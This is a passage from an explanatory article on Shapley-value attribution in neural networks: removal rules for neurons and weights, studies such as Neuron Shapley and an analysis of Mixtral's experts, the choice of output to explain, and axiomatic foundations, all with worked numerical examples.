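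In this example, neuron A feeds neuron B, which outputs 10 in the normal run, and absent neurons output zero. If B recomputes its value from what it receives, B alone gives 0 because it receives nothing from A, and A alone gives 0 because B is absent. Getting 10 requires both neurons, so each scores 5. If B instead keeps its value from the normal run, B alone gives 10, so A scores 0 and B scores 10. Keeping the old value therefore gives all the credit to the last neuron in the chain instead of sharing it with the neurons before it.

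Recomputing is more common because an analyst can just edit the network and run it. With recomputation and average replacement, where both averages are 9.5, the full coalition gives 10 and every other coalition gives 9.5, so A and B score 0.25 each.

### Removing weights

A weight is the same for every case, so replacing it with its average over the data or its value in a contrasting case would not change it. The remaining options are to set it to zero, restore its value from an earlier version of the network, or retrain the network without it. If a weight is 4 now, was 3.9 before the latest round of training, and multiplies an input of 2, its credit is 8 when measured against zero and 0.2 when measured against the earlier value.

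Setting a weight to **zero** deletes a connection, so it suits someone who wants to shrink the network. Zeroing all of a component's output weights removes the whole component, which is how Ji and colleagues remove attention heads. But zero isn't neutral for every weight. Many networks contain scale factors, often near 1, that multiply a whole layer. The neutral value for such a factor is 1, because setting it to 0 would erase the layer instead of leaving it unchanged.

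Depth causes another problem. In a chain of ten weights, the output is the input multiplied by all ten. If absent weights are set to zero, the output is nonzero only when all ten are present, which is one of 1,024 coalitions. Each weight therefore gets a tenth of the output as its score, regardless of how large the weight is. The problem is less extreme in a wide network, which has many parallel paths, but most small coalitions still leave the network unable to function.

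**An earlier checkpoint** (a copy of the network saved during training) supplies a value for every weight, and the scores then divide up the change made by training since then. The intermediate coalitions mix old and new weights in combinations that training never produced. Suppose the output for an input of 1 is the product of two weights, and training changes them from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$. The output is 2 before and after training, but the mixed networks output 4 and 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 and −1.5, although the function has not changed.

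**Retraining** shows what a network could have learned without the part. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) notes that ablation and retraining operate on different models, and the difference is large here because the remaining neurons can learn to do what the missing neuron would have done.

Retraining from scratch cannot distinguish between the neurons of an ordinary layer, because their initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. On average over random starts, a coalition's performance depends only on how many neurons it has in each layer, so by symmetry all the neurons in a layer get the same score. That score measures the benefit of a wider layer, not what a particular trained neuron does.

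### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) is the best-known attribution to components. Its main players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image. An absent filter outputs its average over a set of validation images, so later layers still receive a signal at its usual level. The value of a coalition is the accuracy of the resulting network without retraining, because even brief retraining for every coalition would have taken too much computation.

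With so many players, they could only estimate the scores. Their algorithm draws a random order, starts from the full network and removes the filters one by one, recording how much accuracy falls each time. It saves work in two ways:

- Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it treats the network as dead and gives the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that order.
- It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score, and continues sampling only those filters that might fall on either side of the boundary of the top 100.

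Each of these made the calculation about ten times faster. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the adaptive method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

The scores were concentrated in very few filters. Removing the top 10 reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou compared their scores with conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to chance, but twice as many had to be removed when filters were ranked by conductance.

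The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley scores, since they were computed with the same removal rule and performance measure as the test. Still, the contrast with random filters is striking, and the scores did identify a small group of filters on which the network depends, in the sense that it cannot work when they are fixed at their averages. But a network retrained without them might have done almost as well.

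Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair a network that detected gender from photographs. The network was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test dataset balanced by gender and skin colour. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on that dataset and removed those with the most negative scores. Accuracy rose to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average. Accuracy on the photographs used to develop the network fell only slightly. Since they chose the filters and measured the improvement on the same dataset, the gain on new faces may be smaller.

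### Neurons, experts and image filters

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to three quite different networks in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, using zero replacement or exclusion as the removal rule. They call the method multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis.

Dixit and colleagues first studied small classifiers of handwritten digits, with the hidden-layer neurons as the players. They trained versions with and without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In regularised networks with 200 neurons, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. So the concentration of credit in a few units, which Ghorbani and Zou found in Inception-v3, depends partly on how the network is trained.

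They also tested the common shortcut of judging a neuron by the size of its weights. In unregularised networks with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, weight size had almost no correlation with the Shapley values. The correlation was higher in larger networks and under regularisation, particularly the kind that pushes many weights to zero. Pruning by weight size is therefore safer in a large regularised network than in a small one that uses all its neurons.

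The second network is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight blocks of neurons called "experts". A router selects two of the eight in each layer for every token. The players are the 256 experts, and the explained outputs are scores on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. An absent expert contributes nothing. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

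Removing one particular expert from the first layer reduced average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. Experts in early layers mattered for every task, and those in later layers were more specialised.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on school word problems, of which the model originally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. This is a harder test than the one for Inception-v3, because the ranking came from plain sums and the test used different problems. But it doesn't show how well the other experts could have replaced the removed ones. To measure that, an analyst could send each absent expert's tokens to the router's next choice.

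The third network generates pictures of faces, and its players are 1,987 filters. The output being explained is a set of images. Shapley values can be computed separately for every number in the output, so each filter gets a score for each pixel and colour. A filter's scores form an image that shows where it adds or removes brightness.

Early filters affected broad features of the face, and later ones affected edges and textures. This reverses the usual order in image classifiers, which makes sense for a network that starts with a rough image and adds detail. Dixit and colleagues grouped filters with similar scores and removed whole groups. When they removed a group responsible for teeth, a smiling face had closed lips and still looked realistic. When they also removed the group for eyes, the face had a dark patch around the eyes.

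The closed lips illustrate what it can mean for a component to be absent. With the filters that draw teeth removed, the rest of the network produced a mouth with closed lips instead of leaving a hole in the picture. The filters' scores therefore measure the difference between a mouth with teeth showing and a closed one.

### Learned internal features

Neurons are convenient players because the network is already divided into them, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

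Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP finds the features that matter. They used film reviews, GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one of the model's layers. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features. To treat a feature as absent, they replaced its value with values from 100 background sentences.

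For the causal test, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this shifted the model's preference between the next words "wonderful" and "awful". They did this for 116 features and compared the effects with the scores. With a linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method all give identical scores, so one row of the table covers all of them:

| Score | Rank correlation with the size of the effect | Rank correlation with its direction |
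|---|---|---|
| SHAP and the gradient methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Raw weights of the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only the values 0.256 and 0.410 were statistically significant. With a second, nonlinear probe, SHAP reached 0.279 for size and integrated gradients reached 0.278, and no method predicted direction. The three attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them has found the causes.

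That conclusion is sound, but the results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. The attributions explain the probe, whereas the causal test measures changes in the words GPT-2 predicts. GPT-2 doesn't use the probe, so a score could be completely accurate for the probe and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because they wanted to know whether the scores are informative about the language model.

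The poor result on direction may also come from averaging each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same data, so the difference is mostly sampling error. A feature with weight 2 would score 0.02 if its means were 0.31 and 0.30, and −0.02 if the means were swapped. Raw weights keep their sign, so it isn't surprising that they did better.

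Scores for single sentences don't cancel in this way. Among the features active in a sentence, these scores had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 61% for the probe's weights. When they deleted the sentiment word, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The removal rule may also contribute to the low score, because SHAP compares the shortened sentence with background sentences and uses no information about which features were active before the deletion.

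### An ordering instead of a division

Some researchers look for the important components without dividing credit among them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for an ordering of components in which the first few preserve as much of the model's behaviour as possible, then the first few dozen, and so on. Each set contains the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls in the title.

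The method gives every component a score, starting at zero. At each training step it draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and partly or fully replaces the values of the others with their values from a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original output. Only the final order of the scores matters. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so their sum is not fixed.

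An ordering of components can disagree with their Shapley values even when both are exact. Suppose the output gains 10 if at least one of A and B is present, and C adds 2 independently. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 2. The best single component is A (or equally B), which gives 10. The best pair is A and C, which gives 12, because B adds nothing once A is present. The best order is therefore A, C, B, which puts B last even though it is interchangeable with A. This order is useful for finding a small working part of the network, but B's last place doesn't mean that B does nothing.

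Matryoshka Attribution leads the official ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. It scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how strongly the model's output favours the right answer when only the top-ranked parts are left intact, averaged over different numbers of parts. A selection that always matched the full model would score about 1. At 5.6, the output favours the right answer far more strongly than the full model's does, presumably because the method leaves out parts that weaken that effect.

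Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw in the measure and add another measure based on whether the right answer scores highest. Their method also does well on that one. They compare it with integrated gradients but not with any Shapley estimator, so we can't tell from the benchmark how Shapley values would have ranked.

They also applied the method to weights, and traced a behaviour acquired in fine-tuning to about 1% of them.

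### Building larger units from weights

Individual weights have several disadvantages as players. There are millions or billions of them, and even one random order of arrival would require running the network once per weight. Treating weights separately also changes the scores, as the earlier example of an input with two weights showed. More basically, a single weight may not do anything recognisable by itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write that a network's parameters "do not have an obvious decomposition into parts."

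A layer that doubles two numbers shows what they mean. Its weights can be written as a sum:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. Suppose the inputs are always either equal, such as $(3, 3)$, or opposite, such as $(3, -3)$. For $(3, 3)$, the first part gives $(6, 6)$ and the second gives $(0, 0)$. For $(3, -3)$, the first gives $(0, 0)$ and the second gives $(6, -6)$. Each case therefore requires only one of the two parts, but both of the weights equal to 2. The two zero weights would get Shapley values of zero if absent weights were set to zero, even though each is the sum of a 1 in one part and a −1 in the other.

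The best division into units depends on the data as well as the weights. For example, when one of the two inputs is usually zero, it is better to treat each 2 as a separate part.

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the company Goodfire, search for such units automatically. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices like the two above, which they call subcomponents. Each reads one combination of a layer's inputs and writes one pattern to its outputs. Training pushes the subcomponents towards four properties:

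- Together they add up to the original weights.
- Each case needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, leaves the output the same.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The method enforces the third property by searching for the combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and training against them.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, dividing about 28 million of those weights into roughly 10,000 subcomponents. An average of 205 subcomponents were needed at each position in a text. Keeping only those raised the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents that were kept leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

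The third property holds only in part. On a standard measure of divergence, the output changed by 0.83 after a 20-step search for harmful combinations and by 25 after a 160-step search. Setting all the model's weights to zero changes it by 67. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but these figures mean that most combinations are "unneeded", not all.

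Larger models are a further difficulty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that the largest demonstrations used models with about 100 million weights, and that a mechanism spread over several layers has to be reassembled from subcomponents that each belong to one matrix. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the divisions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation by looking only for the subcomponents that process chosen inputs. For one kind of computer code, this took about 7% of the computation needed for the full division.

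Subcomponents could serve as the players in a Shapley game, and 10,000 players are more manageable than 28 million. Their scores would not always match the division into needed and unneeded subcomponents. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output. The method can mark the first as needed and the second as unneeded, since every combination that contains the first works. The Shapley value also counts the coalitions without the first, where the second produces the output alone, so it gives each subcomponent half the credit.

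## Which output of the model is being explained?

An analyst who has chosen the players and the removal rule must still choose which number to divide among the players. For a model that screens loan applications, it could be the score, the probability computed from the score, the yes-or-no decision or, once the borrower has repaid or defaulted, the error.

### Five outputs for one case

Suppose two inputs add 3 and 2 to a score that starts at 0, and an absent input adds nothing. The table's middle columns give the explained output for each coalition.

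| Explained output | Neither input | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3, 2 |
| 1 if the score is at least 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 if the score is at least 2.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Squared error if the true value is 4 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −9, −6 |
| Squared error if the true value is 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 9, 6 |

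Averaging over the two orders gives the last column:

- Score: the first input adds 3 and the second adds 2, whatever the order.
- Threshold of 4: each input adds 0 alone and 1 after the other, so each gets 1/2.
- Threshold of 2.5: the first input adds 1 in either order, and the second never adds anything.
- True value of 4: the first input changes the error by $1 - 16 = -15$ alone and by $1 - 4 = -3$ after the second, which averages −9. The second changes it by $4 - 16 = -12$ alone and by $1 - 1 = 0$ after the first, which averages −6.
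- True value of 1: the first input changes the error by $4 - 1 = 3$ alone and by $16 - 1 = 15$ after the second, which averages 9. The second changes it by $1 - 1 = 0$ alone and by $16 - 4 = 12$ after the first, which averages 6.

A negative score in the error rows means the input made the prediction more accurate. The prediction is 5 in both rows, but moving it from 0 to 5 reduces the error if the true value is 4 and increases the error if the true value is 1.

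For any additive score that starts at 0 and ends at $p$, an input that adds $a$ gets $a(p - 2y)$ of the change in squared error, where $y$ is the true value. If $y$ were 2.5 here, both inputs would score zero for the error, because the prediction would move from 2.5 too low to 2.5 too high. So an input can have a large effect on the prediction and still score zero for the error.

### Log-odds and probabilities

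Many classifiers add up the effects of their inputs on a scale called log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a total of $s$ corresponds to the probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

Effects that add on the log-odds scale interact on the probability scale. If the scores 0, 3, 2 and 5 in the table are log-odds, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.99. The second input raises the probability by 0.38 on its own but by only 0.04 after the first, because the probability is already close to 1. The Shapley values for the probability are 0.28 and 0.21.

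If the log-odds start at −5 instead of 0, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.50. The second input now adds 0.04 alone and 0.38 after the first, so the inputs reinforce each other instead of overlapping. The Shapley values are still 0.28 and 0.21, because averaging over the two orders hides the difference.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds for this reason, and treats the fact that probabilities don't add as a general limitation of additive explanations. Log-odds are convenient for simple models such as naive Bayes, a classifier that adds one log-odds term per input. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with two classes and a suitable reference distribution, each input's Shapley value in naive Bayes is its log-odds term minus an amount that is the same for every case.

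However, people usually act on probabilities. An input that adds 1 to the log-odds can raise a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99.3% only to 99.8%. A doctor may care about the first change and ignore the second, although both have the same log-odds score.

In SHAP, the default scale depends on the model. According to its documentation in September 2026, SHAP's explainer for tree models explains the "raw" output by default. This output is in log-odds for two-class classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, but in probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. For logistic regression, SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* also gives the scores in log-odds. Two analysts who both keep the defaults can therefore report scores in different units for the same prediction task.

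Users of the tree explainer can ask for probabilities instead, but only with marginal removal. A random forest gets two sets of scores, one for each class. Each score in one set has the same size as its counterpart in the other but the opposite sign, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

### When the signs disagree

If the baseline is fixed and the log-odds are additive in the inputs, an input that raises the log-odds also raises the probability in every coalition, so its Shapley values on the two scales have the same sign. The signs can differ when the removal rule averages over many cases.

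Suppose a model has one input, and half of the other applicants have log-odds of 3 while the other half have −1. Their average is 1, so an applicant with log-odds of 0.8 is 0.2 below average. The others' probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61, so this applicant's probability of 0.69 is 0.08 above average. The input's Shapley value is therefore −0.2 for the log-odds and +0.08 for the probability.

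The sign changes because we converted each case's log-odds to a probability before averaging. If we average the log-odds first and then convert, the starting probability is 0.73 and the input's score is −0.04. An analyst who explains a probability should therefore report whether they averaged or converted first.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often such disagreements occur. They simulated a million cases at a time for a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. In one setting, the log-odds averaged 0 and the inputs' contributions to them had standard deviations of 2 and 1:

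| Outputs compared | Cases where the sign differs | Cases where the most important input differs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |

When the standard deviations were a hundred times smaller, log-odds and probabilities almost never disagreed, because the conversion curve is almost straight over a short range. When they were a hundred times larger, probabilities and decisions almost always agreed, because nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1. These results come from an idealised model with two inputs, so the exact percentages won't carry over to real data, but they show that the problem isn't confined to a few unusual cases.

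Kumar and Chandran also use an example in which two inputs each add 0.1 to an applicant's log-odds, and the bank accepts anyone above 0. The first input's contribution varies widely between applicants (standard deviation 2), while the second's rarely exceeds 0.1 in either direction (standard deviation 0.05). If we know only the first input, acceptance is almost certain because the second is unlikely to cancel it, but if we know only the second, acceptance is barely more likely than rejection. Their formulas therefore give the inputs scores of 0.48 and 0.02 for the decision, although their scores for the log-odds are equal.

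Decision scores also jump at the threshold. With two inputs, each input's score is half a point higher for an applicant just above the threshold than for one just below it, even if the two applicants' details are nearly identical.

Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output the bank uses, which is the decision if it accepts or rejects applications and the probability if it forecasts defaults. This is sensible, but explaining the decision doesn't show how close the case was to the threshold. With the threshold of 2.5 in the first table, the first input would get all the credit whether it added 3 or 30.

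### Errors and performance over a dataset

Attributing an error can show which inputs made the prediction worse. A loss is a measure of error, and Covert and colleagues, in their survey of removal methods, use the name LossSHAP for Shapley values that divide the loss on a single case. SHAP's explainer for tree models can compute these values for the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

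In SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, one person has a log loss of 0.25 and another has 1.76. The model therefore gave the correct answers probabilities of 0.78 and 0.17. The starting value for the scores depends on the correct answer, just as the error with neither input was 16 or 1 in our table. (The software's main documentation describes this option as explaining the logarithm of the loss, but in the worked example the scores and the starting value add up to the log loss itself.)

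Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, extend this from one case to a whole dataset. Their method, SAGE, uses the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $f_S(X_S)$ is the prediction under conditional removal when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The value of a coalition is how much its inputs reduce the average loss, so a positive SAGE score means that the input helps. These signs are the reverse of those in our error rows.

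By additivity, a SAGE score is the average of an input's scores for the loss on each case, so large effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the dataset contains only the two cases from the error rows, and the baseline stays fixed at zero. With the signs reversed, the inputs score $(9, 6)$ for the first case and $(-9, -6)$ for the second, so each input's average is zero.

Analysts often measure overall importance instead by averaging the absolute values of an input's scores across predictions, which here gives 3 and 2. Both measures are correct, because the inputs change every prediction but do not reduce the average error.

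Covert and colleagues prove that no exact SAGE score is negative if the model is optimal and the loss is squared error or log loss. A clearly negative score can therefore indicate that the model uses an input badly, and their experiments show that SAGE can help find corrupted inputs. However, their practical algorithm uses marginal removal, so the scores describe the model more than the data.

A loss can also compare the model's prediction from some of the inputs with its prediction from all of them, without using the correct answer. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists methods that do this. In our example the prediction from all the inputs is 5, so the squared differences for the four coalitions are 25, 4, 9 and 0, and the Shapley values are −15 and −10 regardless of the true value. Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the output,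 belong to this group. These methods suit someone who wants to know what drives the predictions, whether or not they are right.

### An action, its result and a forecast

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes a series of actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's expected return is the total reward it can expect from now on. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things one might explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and a prediction of the outcome.

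In one example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. The car turns right, as the sign indicates, although the route to the left is equally long. The players are the direction and the distance on the sign.

The first output to explain is the probability of turning right. If the car turns at random when it cannot see the direction, seeing it raises this probability from 0.5 to 1, so the direction scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. Beechey and colleagues also describe a car that turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Either piece of information is enough by itself, so each scores 0.25.

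The outcome is how far the car travels. Hiding the sign at this junction might change which way the car turns, but both routes are the same length, so neither piece of information gets any credit.

A prediction could come from an observer who estimates the length of the trip from the distance on the sign. Suppose this observer would guess 6 miles without the sign, and the sign shows 10. For the car that follows only the direction, the scores are:

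| Explained output | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the car turns right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Miles that the car travels | 0 | 0 |
| Observer's estimate of the miles | 0 | 4 |

If the route to the left were 4 miles longer, a car that turned at random would travel 2 extra miles on average. The direction would then score −2 for the miles travelled, and the other two rows would stay the same.

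Hiding information from the car can change where it goes, whereas hiding it from the observer changes only the forecast. Many agents contain a network that estimates the expected return. Running SHAP on this network is easy, but it explains the estimate, not how the agent's information affects the return it actually collects. Beechey and colleagues say that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents often confused these quantities and did not explain outcomes at all.

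*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expected return as the standard outcome to explain, but notes that an agent's behaviour has many other consequences. An analyst could just as well explain the car's risk of an accident.

### Changing the output or the comparison group

To answer a question such as "why did this student not get an A−?", an analyst could change the comparison group, the explained output or both. Pliatsika separates these choices. The analyst could compare the student with people who received an A−, as in the earlier example, or explain an indicator that is 1 if the grade is A− and 0 otherwise.

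We can show all four combinations with that example, in which the student has marks of 85 and 80 and the model multiplies their sum by 0.02. For simplicity, we represent each comparison group by one student with average marks, and we treat predictions from 3.5 up to 3.85 as an A−.

| Explained output | Compared with the class (marks of 70 and 80) | Compared with A− students (marks of 87 and 98) |
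|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade points | exam 0.3, homework 0 | exam −0.04, homework −0.36 |
| 1 if the grade is A−, otherwise 0 | exam 0, homework 0 | exam 0, homework −1 |

In the bottom left cell, every combination of the student's marks and the class averages gives a grade below an A−, so there is no credit to divide. In the bottom right cell, replacing a homework mark of 98 with 80 lowers the grade below an A−, but replacing an exam mark of 87 with 85 does not.

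The comparison group supplies the values that replace the student's marks, and the indicator determines which of the resulting predictions count. An analyst who changes the output to "is the grade A−?" but keeps the same comparison group may learn nothing, as in the bottom left cell.

Pliatsika shows why both choices matter with an invented television show that accepts, rejects or wait-lists applicants. The rules wait-list any man with middling muscle mass, but a woman with the same muscle mass must also exceed a certain height. The show rejects one woman because she is too short. A standard SHAP analysis gives muscle mass the most credit. When Pliatsika explains the indicator for "wait-listed" and compares the woman only with wait-listed applicants, muscle mass gets no credit and gender becomes the main reason.

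The second explanation is closer to what the woman's agent wanted to know. But Pliatsika changed the output and the comparison group together, so the example doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### One prediction or many cases

Studies of inputs and studies of neurons often explain different outputs. Kernel SHAP and the usual SHAP method for trees divide one prediction among its inputs, while Neuron Shapley divides a network's accuracy over many images among its filters. But SAGE attributes performance over a dataset to inputs, and the study of face-generating networks by Dixit and colleagues attributed individual pixels to neurons.

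The two kinds of study typically differ in both the players and the output being explained. Suppose a network has two neurons, each of which passes on one input unchanged, and the network's output is their sum. If absent players are set to zero, each neuron has the same score as the input it passes on, for any given explained output.

Suppose one researcher divides the prediction of 5 among the inputs and reports 3 and 2. Another divides the average squared error among the neurons, using the two cases with true values of 4 and 1, and reports 0 and 0. The whole difference comes from the choice of output to explain, so these results don't show that the inputs matter and the neurons do not.

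Researchers can avoid this mismatch by using the same output for inputs and parameters. Accuracy is an average over cases, so by additivity a neuron's score for accuracy is the average of its scores for whether the model gets each case right. The same calculation works for inputs.

Averaging the Shapley values of individual examples does not work for every measure of performance. Precision, for example, is the share of a classifier's "yes" answers that are correct, and removing a player can change how many "yes" answers there are. An analyst explaining precision therefore has to compute it over the whole dataset for every coalition, whether the players are inputs or neurons.

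## Can axioms or tests pick out the right attribution?

Shapley's theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen the players, the removal rule and the output to explain. Some researchers try to narrow these choices by adding axioms about the model itself. Others test whether the scores lead people to correct conclusions or better decisions.

### Axioms about the model

Shapley's axioms concern the value function $v$, and they single out the Shapley values only as a complete set. Lundberg and Lee held that local accuracy, missingness and consistency are enough. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with absent inputs set to 0 and inputs always added in the order 1, 2, 3. The output stays at 0 until $x_3$ is added, so the scores are 0, 0 and 1. This method has all three properties, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each, so the theorem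 also needs symmetry.

To connect the scores to $f$, Sundararajan and Najmi restate Shapley's axioms for the model. Under the null player axiom, for instance, an input that $f$ never uses must score zero. They also add two axioms. Affine scale invariance requires that the scores not depend on an input's units or zero point, so Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same result. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score.

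Only one method satisfies these axioms together with some technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Baseline Shapley. It computes the Shapley value by replacing absent inputs with their values from a fixed baseline.

Demand monotonicity rules out integrated gradients, which satisfies all the other axioms. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with zero baselines, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. If $x_2$ is 2, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 therefore raises the output but lowers the score of $x_1$ from 1 to 0. Under Baseline Shapley, the score of $x_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1.

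But integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which uses proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

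We can also see this disagreement as one about what counts as a player. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley value becomes integrated gradients when we cut every input's change into many small steps and treat each step as a player. In the cubic example, two steps per input give totals of 175 and 41, and ten steps give 179 and 37.

The Baseline Shapley theorem takes the players and the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi leave the baseline to the user and admit that choosing and interpreting it takes effort. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which preserves several of the axioms.

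The choice of inputs matters just as much. Suppose a model returns a patient's systolic blood pressure, and we compare a patient at 140/90 with a baseline of 120/80. Systolic pressure scores 20 and diastolic pressure scores 0. If the inputs are instead diastolic pressure and the gap between the two readings, the model must add them to get the same output. Each is 10 above its baseline, so diastolic pressure now scores 10. The prediction is the same for every patient, and both sets of scores satisfy every axiom. Affine scale invariance covers a change of units for one input, but not a new input made from two old ones.

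### Should equal functions get equal scores?

Another proposed axiom, implementation invariance, requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because it uses only the model's outputs.

Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because it applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For a network that computes $x_1x_2x_3$ as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, at $(1, 1, 1)$ with zero baselines, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a network that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, it gives half to $x_1$ instead. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure, since the function is symmetric in all three inputs.

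The scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 are also the Owen values when $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group. They reasonably describe a network that multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and are misleading only if the reader takes them to describe the function itself.

Attributions to weights can't satisfy implementation invariance in general. The networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ compute the same function, but one has a single input weight and the other has two, so their scores can't be matched up. Even when two networks have the same number of weights, moving a factor from one layer to the next can shift credit between weights, as in the rescaling example.

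Whether this is a defect depends on what the attribution is for. An auditor who wants to know how a lender's decisions depend on income doesn't need to know how the weights are arranged, so a score that changes with the arrangement is a nuisance. A researcher studying the mechanism wants to distinguish a network that multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first from one that doesn't, and an invariant score would hide the difference. The researcher can instead require the weaker condition that if two hidden neurons trade places along with all their weights, their scores trade places too.

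### One score can fit opposite behaviours

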